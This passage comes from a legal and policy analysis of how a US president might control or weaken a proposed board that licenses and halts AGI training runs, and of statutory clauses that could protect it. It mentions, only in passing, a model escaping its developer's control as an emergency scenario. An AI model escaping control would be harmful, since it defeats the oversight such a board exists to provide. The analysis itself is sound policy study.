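The chair could not issue or revoke a license alone, and a company could ask a court to strike down any licensing decision that the members had not approved. Congress might make an exception for emergencies, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Carter's 1980 plan did this for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by letting its chair act alone during a reactor accident. Under a similar arrangement, the member whom the president had chosen as chair could order a halt alone in an emergency.

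### White House review of the board's rules

Executive Order 14215 would apply to the board from its first day, so the president would not have to sign anything new. The board would need a rule on which training runs require a license, such as those above a certain amount of computing power. OIRA could hold that rule for months.

Delay from OIRA review would hurt a new board more than an old one. While OIRA reviews a draft FTC rule, the commission can still enforce its existing rules. A new board that has not yet issued a rule on which training runs need a license might have nothing to enforce. Even without OIRA review, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest weakness.

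OIRA would not see individual licenses or halt orders in advance, but the order makes the attorney general's legal opinions binding on the board. If the attorney general decided that "training run" covers only new models, not further training of existing ones, a large share of AI development might need no license.

A court could reject that reading if someone with standing sued. The companies it freed would have no reason to sue, and members of the public might be unable to show that it had harmed them, just as the Democratic committees were unable to show harm in the Federal Election Commission case. Courts could more easily enforce a statutory deadline for the board's first rule.

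### Money and staff

OMB could control the board's spending within days through apportionment. Testing an advanced model requires a lot of computing power, which the board would have to rent or buy. If the restriction was lawful, OMB could release money for salaries and offices but forbid spending on computing power. The members could still vote to examine a model, but the staff would be unable to test it.

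The board might sue under the Impoundment Control Act or argue that Congress had set aside a sum for testing. The second argument would be easier to win. The extent of OMB's power over a commission under Executive Order 14215 is unsettled, so this step is an inference.

Staff cuts would need a cooperative chair, whom the president can choose. The administration could put employees on paid leave within days, as it did at the Agency for International Development in 2025, while formal layoffs would probably take months. The board would depend on a fairly small number of people who could test advanced models. AI companies would want to hire them, and they might not come back.

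Without these specialists, the board could also lose court cases. If it halted a training run without good technical evidence, the company could ask a court to overturn the order, and the court might well agree. Cuts can therefore weaken the halt power without any change to the statute.

Unions could ask a court to stop the cuts, but they would probably need a specific law like the one that protected the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

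### A reorganization plan

Congress would first have to revive the president's reorganization authority, which expired in 1984. If it kept the old rules, a reorganization plan could not abolish an "independent regulatory agency" or transfer all its functions, and a board that licenses companies would very likely count as one.

The old rules would still allow a plan to transfer some of the board's functions. The president could propose giving the secretary of commerce the power to issue licenses and halt orders, leaving the five members to publish findings. The members would keep their terms and partisan balance, but companies would no longer need their permission.

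H.R. 1295 would remove the limit, so a single plan could move the whole board into the Commerce Department or abolish the halt power.

This route is unlikely to become available soon, because the bill's deadline for plans is about to pass. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, and a Democratic majority would have little reason to give Trump this power. A later Congress led by the president's party might pass a similar bill, and a plan against the board would then need one simple-majority vote in each house.

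If both houses approved a plan and the president signed the resolution, a court would probably treat the plan like any other law. The court could still hear a claim that the plan violated the Constitution.

### An ordinary statute

Congress could pass a law to abolish the board, move it, or cut its powers, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Swayne & Hoyt*. A court could do very little to stop this if the law was constitutional.

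The board's best protection here is the need for 60 votes in the Senate. Congress is also slow to act on AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That slowness also makes it hard to create a board. A serious AI accident or a rival's sudden lead could make Congress move much faster, as it did after the attacks of 2001.

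The table brings the routes together. "Decided" means that a court has ruled on the same step at another agency.

| Route | Who must agree | How fast | What the board loses | What a court could still stop | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissing members | President | A day | Removal protection | Very little | Decided; inference for licensing |
| Removing the quorum | President | A day, with months to repair | Ability to make decisions | Decisions by too few members | Decided for dismissals; inference for the effect on licenses |
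| Choosing the chair | President | A day | Control of staff and agenda | Orders the chair signs alone | Long practice; inference for emergencies |
| White House review | OIRA or the attorney general | 90 days or more per rule | Final say over rules and legal interpretation | Delay beyond a statutory deadline | Order in force; inference for its limits |
| Apportionment | OMB | Days | Control of spending | Withholding that a statute forbids | Inference |
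| Staff cuts | Chair, with OMB | Days for leave, months for layoffs | Expertise | Cuts that a specific statute forbids | Decided in part |
| Plan under the 1984 rules | Congress to revive the power, then both houses and the president | Up to 90 days of session after revival | Some functions | Little, once approved | Statute, never used |
| Plan under H.R. 1295 | The same | The same | Everything | Little, once approved | Inference from the bill |
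| Ordinary statute | Both houses, with 60 senators in practice, and the president | Usually months or years | Everything | Only what violates the Constitution | Decided |

The six routes that need no vote in Congress are the fastest. A president could use several of them in the same week, for instance by naming a new chair, dismissing two members and having OMB withhold the testing budget. None would move the board into a department, but the remaining members would have little power to resist.

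### A board over a government-run project

The answer changes if the government builds the AGI itself. Suppose the military runs the project, and the same five-member board must license each training run and can halt it. The president would then command the people the board is supposed to restrain.

As before, the president could dismiss members with only a letter, but would have a stronger motive to do so because they would be judging the president's own program.

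The president could also use classification to sideline board members without dismissing them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court let the Navy deny a security clearance to a worker at a submarine base without outside review of its reasons. The Court traced control over secret information mainly to the president's role as commander in chief, and said that courts are reluctant to interfere unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. The case concerned an ordinary employee, so extending it to board members is an inference, but a president could plausibly refuse them clearances or bar them from the project's most sensitive parts. They would then keep their seats but have to vote on training runs they knew almost nothing about.

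Secrecy would also weaken the board's power to publish. Even if OMB had cut their budget, the members could release their findings about a commercial developer and let the public judge, but officials could classify findings about a military project. Sunstein suggests that his commission's first report might have classified and unclassified versions. For a government project, officials who answer to the president would probably decide what went into the unclassified version.

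Halt orders would also be harder to enforce. If the board ordered a stop and the president ordered the project to continue, the engineers and officers would almost certainly obey the president. The board could sue, but a judge might refuse to hear the case because the president could settle a dispute within the executive branch. A private company that ignored a halt order could not avoid a suit on those grounds.

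The president's legal authority would have limits. Congress funds the armed forces and makes rules for them, and it could forbid an unlicensed training run. At the end of *Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts cited *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* as a reminder that a president "is not all powerful". In that 1952 case, the Supreme Court stopped Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. The mill owners could sue because they had lost control of their property, but it is much less clear who could sue over a secret training run, or who outside the project would know about it.

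Congress once tried something similar with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the nuclear weapons program under a five-member civilian commission. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the commission needed the president's consent to produce weapons, and the president could order it to deliver them to the armed forces. Congress abolished the commission by ordinary statute in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

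The 1946 commission ran its project, so its members knew what was happening inside it. The AGI board would only supervise, and would depend on the project's managers for access. A president could also move the work to another agency or a contractor and argue that the board's statute did not cover it. The president would not need to reorganize the board to do this, and its members might not find out until the training run was over.

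## Legal clauses that could resist absorption, and the case against them

Congress probably cannot stop a president from dismissing the members of a board that licenses AI training runs. But it can write the board's statute to make other ways of controlling the board harder to use. Any one clause blocks only one or two of them, so drafters would need several clauses.

### Clauses against a transfer

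The oldest protection is to exempt the board by name. Congress could provide that no reorganization plan may abolish the board or transfer any of its functions, much as it did for 21 agencies in 1939. The word "any" matters because the 1977 ban protected a commission only from losing all its functions.

An exemption blocks only reorganization plans, and Congress could delete it when renewing the president's authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 1295 would delete the ban in the expired statute this way. Drafters could make deletion less likely by putting the exemption in the board's own statute, since H.R. 1295 amends only the general reorganization law. A senator could then argue that a plan covering the board does not qualify for the fast procedure. But if both houses approved the plan anyway and the president signed the resolution, the resolution would override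 the exemption because it is the later law.

Congress could also forbid any agency to spend money on moving the board's functions, staff or records, or on planning such a move. It has used spending bars for related purposes, such as stopping OMB from reviewing certain farm orders in 2011 and halting layoffs in November 2025. Such a bar would block transfers that need no vote in Congress, including agreements for another agency to do the board's work. Justice Gorsuch, in his opinion in the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision, named control of appropriations as the most notable tool Congress has left for influencing how presidents use delegated powers.

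Drafters should put the bar in the board's permanent statute so that it does not expire with an annual spending law. Even a permanent bar would not prevent dismissals, because they cost almost nothing. It also would not make OMB release money for testing models. Congress would have to do that by setting aside a sum for testing in each spending law.

The board's specialists would need separate protection. Gorsuch pointed out that presidents can remove employees' civil service protection by classifying their jobs as policy-making, and that a 2026 rule extended this to tens of thousands of positions, some of them at independent agencies. A Just Security reply to Gorsuch argues that Congress can and should strengthen civil service laws. The board's statute could specify that model testers do not hold policy-making jobs, although *Slaughter* left some doubt about how far Congress can protect civil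 servants.

A duty to report would require the president to publish any planned transfer, with its legal basis, 60 days in advance. In 2018 a Senate committee added a weaker version to its reorganization bill, along with a duty to answer Congress's questions about a plan within 30 days, but the bill never passed. The unions that challenged the 2025 layoffs had to fight in court to see the agencies' plans, which a duty to publish would have given them at the start.

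This clause may be the safest in court, because the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. But officials could report late or classify the details, and a report does not stop a transfer. Congress could strengthen the duty by providing that no transfer takes effect until the report has been public for 60 days. Then, if the secretary of commerce took over the board's powers without a report, a developer could challenge the secretary's orders on that ground.

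### Boards with fewer powers or a different home

Congress could instead create a board that only inspects AI developers and publishes what it finds. Its members might keep their removal protection, because *Slaughter* left open whether investigating and informing count as executive work. The justices contrasted those activities with the power to seek relief in court, so a board that sued companies to enforce its subpoenas might lose the protection. Without subpoenas, it would depend on companies to let its inspectors in.

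A board of this kind is also easy to defund, as the proposal to eliminate the Chemical Safety Board shows. If the board found that a training run was dangerous, it could only warn the people who had the power to stop the run.

Placing the board in the legislative branch would block most of the president's routes to absorbing it. The model is Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general. The reorganization acts of 1945 and 1949 both described the GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, as part of the legislative branch. The plans presidents could submit under those acts were for reorganizing the executive branch.

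In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court limited what such an office may do. A 1985 law set a falling ceiling on the federal deficit. If the deficit was too large, the comptroller general reviewed estimates from OMB and the Congressional Budget Office, decided what cuts the law required and reported them to the president. The president had to order exactly those cuts. Congress could remove the comptroller general by joint resolution for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty.

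Chief Justice Burger, writing for five justices, reasoned that officials obey whoever can remove them, and that Congress therefore controlled the comptroller general even though it was unlikely to use its removal power. Congress may not carry out the laws itself, so Burger concluded that it may not give that job to an officer it controls. He counted interpreting the deficit law and deciding on the cuts as carrying out the law, even though the comptroller general's decision took the form of a report.

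Giving up Congress's removal power might not solve the problem, because Justices Stevens and Marshall agreed with the result for a different reason. They thought the office's long-standing duties made the comptroller general an agent of Congress, whatever the removal rules, and that Congress can make policy that binds the country only by passing a law.

A legislative AGI board could therefore test models and publish the results, but it could not refuse a license or halt a training run. It would also depend on Congress for its budget, and a president might deny it access to a secret government project.

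An AGI board could also be modeled on the Federal Reserve, whose governors have kept their removal protection. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court pointed to the Federal Reserve's budget, which Congress does not control, and to the representatives of private regional banks who help set its policies. The board could fund itself in a similar way by charging license fees and keeping the money, which would make it less dependent on OMB.

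An AGI board probably could not copy the Federal Reserve's removal protection, because the justices based that protection on the history of the early national banks. Copying the Fed's regional banks would do harm, because commercial banks own them and the closest equivalent would be bodies owned by the AI companies that the board licenses.

Removal protection might still be worth writing into the statute. If future justices extended the Federal Reserve's exception to commissions such as the FCC, which Just Security describes as possible, the board would benefit without Congress passing a new law.

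The early banks' history also suggests that the board's statute should have no expiry date. The First Bank's charter ran out in 1811. In 1832 Andrew Jackson, who opposed a national bank he could not control, ended the Second Bank by vetoing the extension of its charter.

### A fallback clause, worked through

When a court decides that a commission cannot have both executive powers and removal protection, it must choose which to strike down. An ordinary severability clause does not settle the choice, because striking down either would cure the problem, as the law professor Michael Dorf explains in *Remedies Revisited in the Removal Case* (Dorf on Law, 2025). Courts have usually struck down the protection and left the powers in place. Dorf recommends that Congress write a fallback clause specifying what should happen if a court rejects the combination.

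The law in *Bowsher* had a fallback clause. If the Court struck down the comptroller general's new role, a joint committee would put the estimated cuts into a resolution for both houses to pass and the president to sign. The law's defenders asked the Court to keep the role and instead strike down the 1921 rule that let Congress remove the comptroller general. The justices refused because Congress had already provided the fallback, and they delayed their judgment for up to 60 days so that Congress could switch to it. Congress then used the fallback to make the cuts, according to Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law*.

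A fallback clause for the AGI board might read:

> The powers to license training runs and to order them halted shall end 180 days after the President removes a member for any reason other than inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, the Board's functions pass to another agency, or a court holds the limits on removal invalid. No officer may exercise those powers after they end. The Board shall keep its powers to investigate and publish.

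The second sentence is a traditional fallback, but since *Slaughter* it would probably destroy the board. The first developer to be refused a license would challenge the limits on removal and very likely win, which would end the licensing power. Drafters should leave out the second sentence and rely on the first sentence alone.

The first sentence would still let the president dismiss anyone, but a dismissal over policy would end the board's strongest powers. A president could object that this punishes the use of a constitutional power. Congress could answer that it never had to create the licensing power and may decide how long it lasts. It is hard to predict which side would win.

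The draft also fails to specify whether companies still need licenses once nobody can issue them. The table compares some possible answers with a statute that has no fallback clause, under two presidents who have opposite aims and each dismiss most of the board.

| Version of the statute | A president who wants to control licenses | A president who wants no licensing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fallback clause | Can appoint allies who decide which companies get licenses | Can leave the board without a quorum, but unlicensed training stays illegal |
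| The powers and the license requirement both end | Has control for 180 days at most | Gets rid of licensing without a vote in Congress |
| The powers end but the requirement stays | Has control for 180 days at most | Makes all large new training runs illegal until Congress acts |
| The powers end, and the Commerce Department may ask a court to halt a run | Must persuade a judge to halt each run | Can tell the department not to bring cases |

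Ending both the powers and the requirement works well against a president who wants to punish particular companies. But it leaves no regulator, and a president who wants that result could get it by dismissing one member. Companies could then train models without fearing prosecution by a later administration, which would make the clause worse than having no fallback.

Whether to accept that risk depends partly on how bad a board under presidential control would be. *An Outline of Congress's Interest in the Slaughter Case* (2025), from Point of Order, a blog on legal issues affecting Congress, argues that such an agency may be worse than none. In 2020 the Supreme Court ended the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau director's protection from at-will removal but kept the agency, partly to avoid disrupting regulation. The Trump administration later tried to eliminate 90 percent of its staff.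 The Federal Housing Finance Agency's director lost similar protection in 2021. The blog alleges that William Pulte, the current director and the official who accused Lisa Cook, has used the job to look for damaging information about the president's opponents.

A writer for Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, worries more that companies will use *Slaughter* to disable agencies, leaving no regulator, and hopes courts will keep finding that Congress would have preferred a dependent agency to none. By including a fallback clause, Congress would tell the courts the opposite, so it should include one only if it would prefer no licensing to licensing under the president's control.

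Keeping the license requirement would deter a president who wants faster AI development, but it might look like a threat. In *Coercing the Judiciary, Hypothetically and Kansas-Style* (2015), Dorf distinguishes fallbacks that substitute one rule for another from coercive ones, which try to frighten judges into upholding a law. In 2015 Kansas passed a provision that would strip its courts of all funding if they struck down a 2014 law on how chief judges are selected. Dorf compares this to blackmail. A legislature may cut a court's budget, but judges who fear for their funding cannot decide a case impartially.

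The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the 2014 law anyway. Within about a month, legislators voted 119 to 0 and 39 to 1 to repeal the funding threat (Associated Press, 2016). Dorf's objection does not apply directly to a clause triggered by a dismissal, because such a clause puts pressure on the president, not on judges. But the votes suggest that Congress might not let a ban on new training runs last long either.

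Letting the Commerce Department go to court is probably the best of these versions, because it keeps some regulation. But it has the same weakness as Anthropic's draft bill, since a president who wanted a dangerous training run to continue could stop the department from suing.

### Why a later Congress can undo any clause

None of these clauses, including any that restrict how the others can be repealed, can bind a later Congress, which has the same power to make laws as the Congress that wrote them. Only a constitutional amendment could protect the board from ordinary legislation. If the board's statute said that no later law may transfer its functions without naming the board, a later law could still transfer them without naming it, as long as its meaning was clear. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) to an 1871 law that required express language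 before a new statute could reduce the penalties for earlier crimes.

A clause can still make a change harder, because the board's opponents must pass a new law to remove it, which in practice takes 60 senators. Even the unenforceable demand for a mention by name would help in court, because a judge would be less likely to treat a vague spending bill as approval of a transfer. Members of Congress would also find it harder to weaken the board without drawing attention.

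Congress should write these protections into the law that creates the board. As Point of Order observes, a president has little reason to sign a bill that makes an existing agency more independent. A president who wants the board might accept the clauses in order to get it.

### Whether to insulate the board at all

AGI strengthens part of the argument for presidential control of a board like this. If AGI changes work and war as much as many people expect, decisions about it may be among the most important a government makes. The Brownlow Committee's complaint about commissions would then matter more, because voters would not have chosen the board's members and could not hold them responsible for a mistake.

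Independent members can also be captured, meaning they come to serve the industry they regulate. Gorsuch's example was William Humphrey, the commissioner in *Humphrey's Executor*, who joined the FTC after a failed Senate campaign. His main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to his party and perhaps his close ties to northwestern lumber companies, which an FTC investigation had recently embarrassed. Removal protection then made him harder to dismiss.

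The danger would be greater for an AGI board because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Congress could ban members from owning AI stocks or taking industry jobs soon after they leave the board, but this would make it harder to recruit experts. Presidential control would not reliably solve the problem, since AI companies can also win over a president.

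Emergencies, such as a model escaping its developer's control, are another reason to prefer a single decision-maker, because a board would respond more slowly. Some protections would slow it down further. For example, if decisions needed more than a bare majority, the president's party would have to win a vote from the other side, and the Congressional Research Service warns that an agency might then act slowly or not at all.

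Congress could deal with much of this by letting the president or any one board member stop a training run for a few days, but requiring a vote to extend the halt or license a new run. This would not help if the government needed to use an advanced system quickly, perhaps to defend against an attack by another country's AI. A board that could delay the system's use might do serious harm.

Supporters of insulation reply that one person's control of AGI is itself the danger. A president now depends on many soldiers, investigators and lawyers, who can refuse an unlawful order or make it public. If AGI could do their work and obeyed only the president, this check would disappear. Elections might not replace it, because a president could use the same systems to influence the next election or ignore the result.

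Parts of this reply appear in opinions on both sides of *Slaughter*, although the justices were not discussing AI. Gorsuch, who voted for presidential control, quoted James Madison's warning about the "accumulation of all powers" in the same hands, even elected ones. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor named nuclear energy as a subject that Congress and presidents had kept at a distance from party politics so that decisions would not depend only on whom officeholders favored.

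The reply is a strong argument for giving someone besides the president the power to refuse a training run, but a much weaker one against letting the president order a halt. It applies most clearly to a project the government runs itself. A president who only licenses private developers has less control over what their systems do, though threatening to withhold licenses could give the president a good deal of influence.

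Some of the disagreement is about facts. Nobody knows whether AGI could replace enough officials that a president would no longer need their cooperation, or how quickly an AI emergency would develop. It is also unclear whether AI companies would capture a board more easily than a department. Research could narrow these disagreements, but Congress may have to decide before there is good evidence.

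Other disagreements are about values and could remain even if people agreed on all the facts. People might disagree about whether it is worse to trust five unelected people or one elected person whom voters cannot quickly stop. They might also disagree about how much delay to accept in return for a check on the president, especially if a rival country would not wait.

Neither kind of disagreement settles what the Constitution allows. Just Security reports that Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Cook*, called policy arguments for an independent banking agency "ultimately arguments against the Constitution". On that view, supporters of an insulated AGI board could be right about the danger and still need a constitutional amendment.
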